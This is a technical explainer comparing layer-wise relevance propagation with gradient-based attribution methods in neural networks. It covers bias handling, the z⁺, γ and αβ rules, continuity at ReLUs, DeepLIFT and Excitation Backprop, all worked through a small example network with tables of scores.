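At a pre-activation of 2, tanh is almost flat, so the gradient nearly vanishes, while LRP still passes on about half of the signal. For functions that pass through the origin, such as tanh, the ratio of activation to pre-activation is the average derivative between 0 and z_j. SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, is negative for negative pre-activations, and there the gradient and LRP can pass on signals with opposite signs.

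The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so without ε the ratio of its output to its input z_j would grow without limit as z_j approaches zero from above. Ancona and colleagues suspect that this is why LRP-ε failed in their experiments with the sigmoid and with softplus, which is also positive at zero.

### Who owns the bias?

Suppose unit h2 has a bias of −1, so that h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At x = (4, 1), its activation falls from 5 to 4 and the output falls from 7 to 5. The same units are active, so the gradient is still (1, 3) and gradient times input is still (4, 3). These two scores add up to 7, which is 2 more than the output.

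LRP-0 also gives (4, 3) if the denominator includes the bias. Unit h2 has a relevance of 2·4 = 8 and a pre-activation of 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, so it sends 8 to x1, 2 to x2 and −2 to the bias. Unit h1 still sends −4 to x1 and 1 to x2. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes a bias as the weight of an extra unit with a constant activation of 1 and no connections below it. Kindermans and colleagues treat biases in the same way, so their proof also covers them. The relevance of a bias is b_j · ∂f/∂b_j, which here is −1·2 = −2.

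If a programmer leaves the bias out of the denominator, h2 splits its relevance of 8 in the ratio 4 to 1, into 6.4 and 1.6. In total, x1 then receives 2.4 and x2 receives 2.6, so x2 ranks first. Spreading the bias's share equally over the unit's inputs gives a third result.

| Treatment of the bias | x1 | x2 | Bias | Sum of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the denominator | 4 | 3 | −2 | 7 |
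| In the denominator, share divided equally | 3 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Left out | 2.4 | 2.6 | – | 5 |

Without the bias, the scores no longer match gradient times input, but they are not arbitrary. The bias acts as a threshold, because h2 is active only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and the resulting reduction in h2 is split between the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The scores 2.4 and 2.6 agree with those of Integrated Gradients. This method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in each input. With a baseline of zero, h2 is inactive for the first fifth of the line, where the gradient is (−1, 1). After that, the gradient is (1, 3). The averages are 0.6 and 2.6, and multiplying them by 4 and 1 gives 2.4 and 2.6.

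This agreement depends on the bias being negative. With a bias of +1, h2 is active along the whole line, so Integrated Gradients gives (4, 3), while LRP without the bias in the denominator gives (5.6, 3.4).

Software packages can handle biases differently. Koenen and Wright compared the packages innsight and innvestigate on a network with one input of 1, one weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, whose output is 0.75. For the αβ-rule with α = 1, innsight returns a relevance of 0.75 and innvestigate returns 1. Koenen and Wright suspect that innvestigate adds the bias to the sum of positive contributions even though the bias is negative. A published LRP heatmap is therefore hard to reproduce without a description of how biases were handled.

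Batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the values in a layer, can also add biases to convolutional networks. Samek and colleagues merge batch normalisation layers with the neighbouring weights before applying LRP, which makes the shift part of the bias.

### Scoring biases or removing them

One remedy is to report the scores of the biases along with those of the inputs. The 2019 paper on full-gradient representation does this for gradients. For a ReLU network, its decomposition is:

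f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

In the example this is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, so the total is correct, and the input scores stay the same. A convolutional layer applies each bias at every position in the image, so the bias scores form maps of their own. These scores are harder to interpret than pixel scores because they belong to features inside the network.

The other remedy is to build networks without biases. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows that gradient times input then equals Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number, so no unit switches on or off. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to x, so its average equals its value at x. The scores also add up to the output. In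 the original example network, halving the input to (2, 0.5) halves the output to 3.5 and leaves the gradient at (1, 3).

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. They measured top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class was among the five highest scores) and the average relative difference between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

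| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input give very different scores in a network with biases. Without biases, the scores differ only by a small error, which comes from approximating the average in Integrated Gradients with a finite number of steps. That approximation typically takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas gradient times input takes one. Removing the biases lowers the network's accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

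Removing the biases also made AlexNet's predictions insensitive to contrast. Multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies all class scores by 0.3, so their ranking doesn't change. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply as Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast.

A network without biases always outputs zero for an input of zero, which is unsuitable for some tasks. Hesse and colleagues advise first checking how removing the biases affects accuracy. The approach also requires training a new network, so it cannot explain one that is already in use.

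### How the γ-rule and the z⁺-rule depart from the gradient

LRP-0 matches gradient times input because the denominator at each active unit equals the unit's activation. The z⁺-rule divides by the sum of the positive contributions instead, written here as z_j⁺. For non-negative inputs and no biases, its relevances are R_i = a_i c_i, with:

c_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ · (a_j / z_j⁺) · c_j

This differs from the chain rule by omitting negative weights and multiplying the signal at each active unit by a_j / z_j⁺, which is less than 1 whenever the unit has negative contributions. In the example network, the output has positive contributions of 10 and a score of 7, so its factor is 0.7. Unit h2 has no negative contributions, so its factor is 1. Both inputs therefore have c = 0.7·2 = 1.4. Unit h1, which lowers the gradient for x1 and raises the gradient for x2, does not affect c.

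Under the γ-rule with γ = 1, the factors are 7/17 at the output, 3/7 at h1 and 1/2 at h2. These factors don't fully undo the increase in the positive weights, because the positive weights have grown relative to the negative ones.

LRP-0, the γ-rule and the z⁺-rule split relevance the same way at any unit whose contributions are all positive. Unit h2, for example, splits its relevance 4 to 1 under each rule. A rule that favours positive contributions can differ from gradient times input only at units with both positive and negative contributions.

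### LRP by automatic differentiation

Deep learning libraries calculate gradients automatically from the code for the forward pass. They can also calculate relevances, because these LRP rules amount to backpropagation with altered local factors. Ancona and colleagues do this in TensorFlow by replacing the derivative of each activation function with its output divided by its input. They then run the usual gradient calculation and multiply the result by the input, which gives the LRP-ε scores.

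Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, change the forward pass instead. They use an operation called detaching, which makes the library treat a number as a constant when it calculates derivatives. With square brackets around the detached part, their replacements for an activation function and for a pre-activation under the z⁺-rule are:

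- σ(z) becomes z · [σ(z)/z]
- z_j becomes z_j⁺ · [z_j/z_j⁺]

Neither replacement changes the value of the forward pass, but the first has the derivative σ(z)/z, and the second produces the factor that the z⁺-rule needs. Earlier researchers had already used this technique, and Arras and colleagues contributed a complete set of proofs. They also suggest checking any LRP implementation by setting all biases to zero and testing whether the input relevances add up to the logit, as they should.

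Ordinary linear layers need no changes under LRP-0, because their standard derivative is already correct. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, only the activation functions, attention and normalisation layers need modifying. *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, from the documentation of the LRP software library LXT, works through SiLU as an example. Since SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, the ratio SiLU(z)/z is the sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1.

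The new approach is also faster than LXT's earlier rule-by-rule calculation. Arras and colleagues measured speedups of 1.8 to 2 times on the language model BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times on Llama-3.2-1B. LXT has since adopted the new approach. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* still offers the slower calculation for debugging and for understanding how LRP works, but recommends the gradient version for other purposes.

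The modified factors make a large difference in language models. Arras and colleagues had models choose between the singular and plural form of a verb in more than 28,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They checked how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens (words or parts of words) that each method scored highest. For Llama-3.2-1B, this happened 88% of the time with AttnLRP, a variant of LRP designed for transformers, 69% with an earlier LRP version and 37% with gradient times input. Random scores reached 24%. The gap reflects the rules for attention and normalisation as well as the factor σ(z)/z, so this test cannot separate their effects. Multiplying the gradient by the input can also lower the result. On the smaller BERT model, the size of the gradient alone scored 78%, the same as AttnLRP, while gradient times input scored 29%.

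### Does LRP use gradients?

Binder and colleagues wrote in 2016 that LRP "does not use gradients", unlike the backpropagation used in training. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) described LRP as a method without gradient calculations, several years after the proofs. This description fits the formulas, which contain activations and weights but no derivatives. But it is wrong about the results of LRP-0 in a ReLU network, where the relevances equal the gradient times the input. LRP-ε with a small ε gives approximately the same relevances.

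Under LRP rules other than LRP-0, relevance can depend on how a network's units are connected, whereas a gradient depends only on the function the network calculates. For positive inputs, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2) both equal x1. At x = (4, 1), LRP-0 gives the relevances (4, 0) for both networks. The z⁺-rule gives (4, 0) for the first and (3.2, 0.8) for the second, so x2 receives relevance for an output that does not depend on it. No formula that uses only the input and the gradient of the network's function could produce both of the z⁺-rule's results.

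Software that calculates the z⁺-rule by automatic differentiation takes the gradient of a modified function, not of the original network. With the detached factors held constant, the example network becomes 1.4·x1 + 1.4·x2 around x = (4, 1). Both functions equal 7 at that point, but raising x2 by 1 adds 1.4 to the modified function and 3 to the original.

Ancona and colleagues similarly regard LRP-ε as a gradient method only for certain activation functions. This distinction matters when researchers use relevance in place of derivatives. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, derivatives reveal which past variables influence a time series. They estimate these influences from the average size of LRP relevances in a transformer, because they consider LRP less noisy than the raw gradient. The theorem is about derivatives,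 so it supports this estimate only to the extent that relevances and derivatives identify the same variables.

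## How does each method pass through a ReLU?

In the gradient pass, a ReLU acts as a switch because its local derivative is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In their 2015 evaluation of heatmaps, Samek and colleagues state that LRP instead passes relevance down through a ReLU unchanged, ignoring the rectification.

An inactive unit gets no relevance, because its activation of zero contributes nothing to the units above it. The gradient signal reaches such a unit but goes no further. The flat rule and the w²-rule ignore activations, so they would send relevance to inactive units if used between hidden layers.

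### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other methods send a signal backward through the network as the gradient does, but apply a different test at each ReLU. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find the image pattern that caused a hidden unit to activate. The procedure sets all other activations in that unit's layer to zero and works down to the pixels. At each layer it undoes the max-pooling, applies a ReLU to the backward signal, and runs the filters in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues compared these steps with backpropagation and found that only the ReLU step differs. Backpropagation checks the sign of the unit's forward input, while deconvolution checks the sign of the backward signal.

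Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), applies both tests and passes the signal only if the unit is active and the signal is positive. In the example network at (4, 1), the signals that arrive at h1, h2 and h3 are −1, 2 and 4. The three methods treat them as follows:

| Method | Signal passes if | h1 | h2 | h3 | Scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit is active | −1 | 2 | 0 | (1, 3) |
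| Deconvolution | the signal is positive | 0 | 2 | 4 | (−2, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | both | 0 | 2 | 0 | (2, 2) |

Deconvolution gives (−2, 6) at every input, because its calculation doesn't depend on x. These scores happen to equal the gradient wherever x2 is larger than x1, since h2 and h3 are the active units there. At (4, 1), the score of −2 for x1 has the wrong sign, because a small increase in x1 raises the output. In a network with max-pooling, deconvolution does depend partly on the image, because it uses the position of the largest activation in each pooling group. Samek and colleagues note that without pooling layers it shows only average features and doesn't explain the particular image.

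The network in *Striving for Simplicity* had no pooling layers, and deconvolution produced no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. Its designers therefore needed a new method, guided backpropagation. They then added max-pooling to the trained network to supply the positions of the maxima, which deconvolution needs. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without these positions, while deconvolution failed completely without them. They judged the results by how the images looked, and they point out that neither method computes a true gradient.

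Guided backpropagation also omits real effects. Its scores of (2, 2) are the derivatives of 2·h2 alone, so they leave out the way x2 raises the output by making h1 smaller. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a case in which an input loses its whole score:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

At x = (3, 1) the output is 1, and raising x2 lowers it at a rate of 1. The signal that reaches the inner unit ReLU(x2) is negative, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation both stop it there and give x2 a score of zero. LRP-0 gives x2 a relevance of −1. The z⁺-rule gives it zero because the inner unit's contribution to the output is negative. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) argues that this kind of filtering, which keeps only positive values, produces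 maps that barely change when the network's weights are random.

### Does LRP avoid the gradient's jumps?

The gradient is discontinuous where a ReLU switches on or off, so a tiny change in the input can change the signal abruptly. For this reason, Samek and colleagues expect gradient heatmaps to show mostly local features. They argue that LRP does not multiply its signal by a discontinuous function, so its heatmaps favour global features, such as everything that makes up a car.

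In the example network, lowering x1 from 1.01 to 0.99 while x2 stays at 1 turns h1 off and h3 on. The output barely changes, from 4.01 to 4.02.

| Method | Scores at (1.01, 1) | Scores at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 3) | (−2, 6) |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | (1.01, 3.00) | (−1.98, 6.00) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | (1.50, 2.48) | (−0.01, 3.98) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (1.07, 1.08) | (1.02, 1.10) |
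| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (2.01, 2.00) | (1.94, 2.08) |
| z⁺-rule | (2.01, 2.00) | (1.98, 2.04) |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (−3.99, 8.00) | (1.94, 2.08) |

LRP-0 equals gradient times input, so it jumps in the same way. The missing switch makes no difference because LRP-0 divides by the pre-activation. This division cancels the unit's own small relevance, so an active unit j sends unit i a message of a_i w_ij g_j even when z_j is close to zero, and the message disappears as soon as the unit turns off. The size of the jump therefore depends on the contributions that cancel inside the unit, not on how much the input changes. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* proves this for ReLU networks in general. The jumps of all inputs, including biases, sum to zero, so the total relevance stays correct while its distribution among the inputs changes abruptly.

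With ε above zero, the message carries an additional factor of z_j / (z_j + ε), which falls to zero as z_j does. This makes LRP-ε continuous, but the change that replaces the jump is steep when ε is small, because the factor reaches one half when z_j equals ε. With ε = 0.01, the scores in the table still change a great deal over a distance of 0.02.

The z⁺-rule divides by the sum of the positive contributions. For h1 at (1.01, 1), this sum is 1.01 even though the pre-activation is only 0.01, so the messages from h1 shrink along with its relevance. The γ-rule has the same advantage because it enlarges the positive contributions, which keeps the denominator away from zero.

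The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 makes the largest jump in the table. At (1.01, 1), h1 makes the only negative contribution to the output, so it receives the whole β share, a relevance of −4.01, however small that contribution is. When h1 turns off, that share vanishes. According to the 2026 paper on Filippov networks, the αβ-rule is continuous at a ReLU, except that it can jump when a unit turns on and makes the first contribution of its sign to some unit above, as h1 does here. Most units in a large network already have many contributions of both signs, so these jumps should be rarer there than in a network with three hidden units.

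Samek and colleagues used this αβ-rule in their evaluation, along with LRP-ε at ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. Their argument about continuity therefore holds for some LRP rules but not for LRP in general.

### Measuring continuity

Montavon and colleagues propose that nearly equivalent inputs should have nearly equivalent explanations, and measure this by the largest value of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

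over all pairs of inputs. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the distance between the inputs. For the two points in the table, the ratio is about 300 for LRP-0 and about 4 for the z⁺-rule. Moving the points closer together across the line x1 = x2 would make the ratio for LRP-0 grow without limit.

A small ReLU network that calculates max(x1, x2) for positive inputs shows how the methods differ. Gradient times input gives the whole output to the larger input, so the scores jump where the inputs are equal. When x1 is larger, the z⁺-rule gives x1 − x2/2 to x1 and x2/2 to x2, so the scores change without a jump at that point. In a second test, a handwritten 2 moved across the image, and the relevance scores were totalled in each quarter of it. The network's output changed little, but the scores from sensitivity analysis and gradient times input varied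 strongly. Only the scores from LRP with the z⁺-rule in the hidden layers changed reasonably smoothly.

The smoothness in the first example depends on how the network calculates the maximum. If it uses a single max-pooling unit, the usual LRP treatment sends all relevance to the larger input, so under every rule the relevance jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as the inputs cross at 1. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a pooling unit's relevance in proportion to the activations in its group, which restores continuity. With this change, LRP-0 no longer exactly matches gradient times input in networks with max-pooling.

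The Filippov paper measures the effect on VGG-16 by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs and comparing the relevance maps before and after. The noise switches 176 of the 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changes which input is largest in 2,785 max-pooling groups.

| Rule | Median change in the relevance map |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.073% |
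| z⁺-rule | 0.06% |

The LRP-0 map changes about 25 times as much as the z⁺ map. Many units and pooling groups switch at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change comes from the ReLUs. The αβ-rule does almost as well as the z⁺-rule here, which fits the expectation that its exception matters little in a large network.

Continuity alone is a weak test of an explanation. Deconvolution passes it perfectly in the example network by ignoring the input altogether.

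### Shattered gradients

Frequent jumps of this kind cause the gradient shattering that makes LRP-0 noisy in deep networks. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), using networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random weights. They calculated the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The derivative changed gradually with one hidden layer, resembling Brownian motion, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

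They explain this by counting active paths. They assume that half of the units in each layer are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs, so a unit that is active for the first input has a one in two chance of being active for the second. A path through L hidden layers that is active for the first input is therefore active for the second with probability 1/2^L. Because the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, and only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. The correlation between the gradients is therefore also 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

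Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 such layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the part that each layer adds is scaled down to a tenth.

These results concern networks before training, so they do not show how noisy a trained classifier's heatmap will be. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The z⁺-rule is less susceptible to shattering than LRP-0, which inherits it from the gradient. The gradient is a sum of positive and negative terms that largely cancel, so replacing some of the active paths can change it completely. The z⁺-rule sums only positive terms, so replacing some of them changes the total much less.

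Smoothing can also hide real features of a network's behavior. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute noisy gradient maps to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. Methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by in effect explaining a surrogate model, and they call the resulting loss of faithfulness an explanation gap. The example network has a sharp transition at x1 = 1. Lowering x1 slightly from (1.01, 1) lowers the output, but once x1 is below 1, lowering it further raises the output, which reaches 5 at (0.5, 1). The gradient jumps at this reversal, but the z⁺-rule doesn't reveal it because it gives each input a relevance of about 2 on both sides.

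Gradient times input gives the same scores as LRP-0 without any division, so small denominators do not cause the noise in LRP-0 maps, although Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) blame them in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds and found that the pixels with the highest LRP-0 scores did not represent the digits well. Their alternative divides by the number of inputs to a unit instead of by its pre-activation. This removes the jump at a ReLU, because the messages from a unit now shrink with its activation.

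### When an inactive unit matters

A unit that is off can still explain an output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive and the derivative is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x a score of zero. This score correctly describes the effect of small changes in x, but it doesn't explain the output of 1, since x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

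LRP does not avoid this problem here. The ReLU has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the output, and LRP-0 assigns the entire output of 1 to the bias. Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP avoids the problem by taking large steps instead of infinitesimal ones, but their description suits tanh better, because LRP still passes on part of the signal where tanh is almost flat.

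DeepLIFT, the method by Shrikumar and colleagues, can account for an inactive ReLU because it compares each activation with its value for a reference input. It explains the difference between the two outputs. In place of the derivative of an activation function it uses a multiplier:

m = (change in activation) / (change in pre-activation)

With x = 0 as the reference, the pre-activation in this network changes from 1 to −1 and the activation from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1/−2 = 1/2. The input changes by 2, and both weights on the path are −1. The score of x is therefore 2 · (−1) · 1/2 · (−1) = 1, which equals the change in the output. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same score.

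Whether an inactive unit affects DeepLIFT's scores depends on the reference. In the example network with a reference of (0, 0), h3 is off at both the reference and (4, 1), so its multiplier is zero and DeepLIFT gives (4, 3), like LRP-0. With a reference of (1, 4), the output falls from 22 at the reference to 7 at (4, 1). The activation of h3 falls from 3 to 0, which accounts for 12 of the 15 points lost. DeepLIFT scores x1 at −1.5 and x2 at −13.5, so the drop in x2 explains most of the fall, partly because it turned h3 off. LRP-0 can't show this because it uses only the contributions at (4, 1).

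Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a network that detects two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, in the same DNA sequence. In their example sequence, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns, but gradient times input misses GATA. The network used a variant of the ReLU with a learned slope for negative values, so the example is not a pure case of inactive units. It still shows that a pattern can be necessary for a prediction even when gradient times input gives it little credit.

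### Smooth activation functions

GELU, another smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies the pre-activation by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

LRP-0 uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope. For GELU, this ratio is Φ(z), which always lies between 0 and 1. The slope is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where φ is the normal density, and it can be negative or larger than 1.

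| Pre-activation | GELU output | Ratio used by LRP-0 | Slope used by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

At a pre-activation of −1, GELU's ratio of output to pre-activation is positive and its slope is negative. The two can also have opposite signs with SiLU. GELU dips below zero for moderately negative pre-activations and reaches its lowest point near −0.75. To the left of this point, raising the pre-activation lowers the output, so the slope is negative. LRP-0 uses the ratio instead. At −1, the unit's output is a small positive fraction of what a linear unit would output, and LRP-0 passes on the same fraction of the signal.

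A unit with a negative pre-activation therefore no longer outputs zero. Its small negative output contributes to the units above, so the unit can receive relevance, and active and inactive units now differ only in degree.

The jumps at zero also disappear. If GELUs replace the three ReLUs in the example network, moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) changes the LRP-0 scores only from (−0.54, 4.44) to (−0.55, 4.47). The gradient is continuous too, so Samek and colleagues' objection applies to the ReLU and not to gradients in general. Scores can still change quickly if the weights are large, because a small change in the input then moves the pre-activation across the whole curved part of the GELU.

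The Filippov paper reports a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the LRP-0 and gradient times input maps for ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier with GELUs. A correlation of 1 would mean that both maps rank the pixels in the same order. Part of the difference comes from the layer normalisation steps, which divide activations by their standard deviation. LRP-0 holds this standard deviation constant in the backward pass, while the gradient accounts for how it changes with the input.

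## Do activations or sampled paths decide which units are active?

The forward activations decide which units are active in both the gradient pass and the LRP pass, and neither pass uses random sampling. Descriptions of some related methods do involve randomness. Excitation Backprop scores a unit by the probability that a random walk visits it, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over randomly altered inputs. The word "path" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a chain of units inside the network or a route through the space of possible inputs.

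### The output as a sum over paths

A ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by 1 if the unit is active and by 0 if it isn't. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, call this factor a gate. Multiplying out all the layers of a ReLU network without biases turns its output into a sum over paths:

f(x) = Σ_p x_p · A_p(x) · v_p

Here x_p is the value of the input where path p starts, and v_p is the product of the weights along the path. A_p(x) is the product of the gates, so it is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. The example network has six paths:

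| Path | Product of weights | Active at (4, 1)? | Amount carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → output | −1 | yes | −4 |
| x1 → h2 → output | 2 | yes | 8 |
| x1 → h3 → output | −4 | no | 0 |
| x2 → h1 → output | 1 | yes | 1 |
| x2 → h2 → output | 2 | yes | 2 |
| x2 → h3 → output | 4 | no | 0 |

The amounts in the last column add up to the output, 7. As *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) points out, the derivative with respect to an input is the sum of the weight products over the active paths that start at that input. Here, the gradient is (1, 3). Gradient times input and LRP-0 instead sum the amounts in the last column for each input, which gives (4, 3).

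The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. A network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 units has about 6.3 billion paths. A backward pass doesn't have to list them, because paths that share their upper part also share the calculation for it.

The sum shows how much each open path carries but not which inputs opened it. The path from x2 through h1 is open only because x1 contributes 4 to h1, which outweighs the −1 from x2. If x1 fell to zero, h1 would turn off and the path would carry nothing. Gradient times input and LRP-0 both treat the gates as fixed, so neither gives x1 any credit for keeping this path open.

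The gates can hold much of what a network has learned. Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated them from the weights by using two networks of the same shape, one to supply the gates and the other the weights. They froze the gates at different stages of training and trained new weights from a random start. On images of digits and everyday objects, the new weights generalised as well as an ordinary ReLU network when the gates came from late in training, and worse when they came from early on. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates store almost all the information that a ReLU network learns.

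### Excitation Backprop as a random walk

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) wanted to locate objects in images using classifiers trained only on image labels. They started from a model of human visual attention in which the units of each layer compete and the winners pass the signal down. Strict competition only sorts units into winners and losers, so they replaced it with a random competition that gives every unit a probability of winning.

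The walk starts at an output unit. From unit j, it moves to a unit i in the layer below with probability P(i | j) proportional to the activation of i times its positive weight to j. If no activation is negative, these probabilities are the fractions that the z⁺-rule uses to split relevance. A unit's score is the probability that the walk visits it.

At x = (4, 1), only h2 contributes positively to the output, so the walk always moves to h2. From there it moves to x1 with probability 4/5 and to x2 with probability 1/5. The scores are therefore (0.8, 0.2), and multiplying them by the output of 7 gives (5.6, 1.4), the result of the z⁺-rule.

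One backward pass gives the exact probability of visiting each unit, without simulating the walk. The probability for unit i is the sum of P(i | j)·P(j) over the units j above it. Zhang and colleagues use this exact calculation. A simulation of 100 walks would give only an estimate, with about 80 walks ending at x1 and a typical error of 4 walks.

The walk can't visit an inactive ReLU unit. Unit h3 has the largest weight to the output, but its activation is zero, so its probability is zero. If the input moves to (1, 4) and the weights stay the same, h1 turns off and h3 turns on with an activation of 3, so the walk can now visit h3 but not h1. It moves to h2 with probability 10/22 and to h3 with probability 12/22, and the input scores become (0.09, 0.91).

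An active unit can also have a probability of zero. At (4, 1), h1 is active, but the walk never visits it because its weight to the output is negative. Restricting the walk to positive weights can remove information about the class from the map, but it doesn't affect which units are active.

Excitation Backprop assumes that activations are never negative and that a larger activation means more confidence that the unit's feature is present. Subtracting the average image from the input can make pixel values negative, so in that case Zhang and colleagues stop the walk before it reaches the pixels. For activation functions with a negative lower limit, such as tanh, they shift the activations upward so that the lowest possible value becomes zero. The walk can then visit a unit whose original activation was zero, because its shifted value is positive.

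For a classifier with about 18,000 tags, Zhang and colleagues show maps for a photograph of a man, a woman and a boy. The map for "couple" highlights the two adults, while the map for "father" concentrates on the child. They take this as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with the presence of a child.

LRP-0 has no such interpretation because its fractions can be negative or larger than 1. At the output of the example network, they are −3/7 and 10/7.

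### Sampling by weight alone

In *Artificial Neural Networks generated by Low Discrepancy Sequences*, Keller and Van keirsbilck (2021) draw random paths through a network without using the activations. They do this to reduce the computation needed to run networks. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace a sample of the light paths between a lamp and a camera instead of calculating all of them.

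One method starts from a trained network and traces paths from the outputs to the inputs, choosing each connection with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. It keeps the connections on the sampled paths and deletes the rest. On several well-known image classifiers, keeping about 10% of the connections in the fully connected layers caused no notable loss of accuracy.

In the example network, the weights into the output are −1, 2 and 4, so this kind of sampling would choose h1 with probability 1/7, h2 with 2/7 and h3 with 4/7. All weights into the hidden units have the same absolute value, so each input would receive half of the paths, whatever its value. At (4, 1), more than half of the paths would run through h3, which contributes nothing to the output.

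That would be a poor explanation of the prediction, but it is reasonable for building a sparse network, which has to work for all inputs. Deleting h3 would make the output wrong whenever x2 is larger than x1. Keller and Van keirsbilck use sampling to decide which connections exist, but the sparse network's ReLUs still switch on and off with each input, so activations determine which of those connections carry a signal.

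### Choosing among the active paths

Some methods of explanation use only part of the active network. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, argue that an explanation based on all active units can mix evidence for and against a class. They illustrate this with a small network:

- p = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- q = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4)
- y = ReLU(p − q + 2) − 1

A positive y means the positive class. At (1, 4), p is 3, q is 1 and y is 3. The gradient through p is (−1, 1) and the gradient through q is (−1, −1), so the full gradient is (−2, 0). This suggests that x2 doesn't matter, and a small increase in x2 does leave y unchanged. Lim and colleagues keep only p, the unit that supports the positive class, and obtain (−1, 1), which they regard as a more consistent explanation. It shows that x2 supports the class through p but leaves out the equal and opposite effect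 through q.

The algorithm works down from the output. In each layer, it multiplies the activations by the weights of the paths selected so far, compares the results across classes, and keeps a limited number of units that favour the target class. In the example network, keeping only h2 would give the scores (8, 2), which add up to 10 because they leave out the −3 from h1.

Different selections can highlight different parts of an object. In a photograph of a fox, one selection highlighted the eyes and another an ear. In a photograph of a mantis that the classifier had mistaken for a prison, the selection for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars.

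Lim and colleagues tested the scores with VGG-16 on ten ImageNet classes. They inserted pixels in order of their scores and measured how quickly performance rose, and in a separate test they deleted them and measured how quickly it fell.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.822 | 0.255 |
| Gradient times input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
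| Integrated Gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Selected paths | 0.936 | 0.179 |

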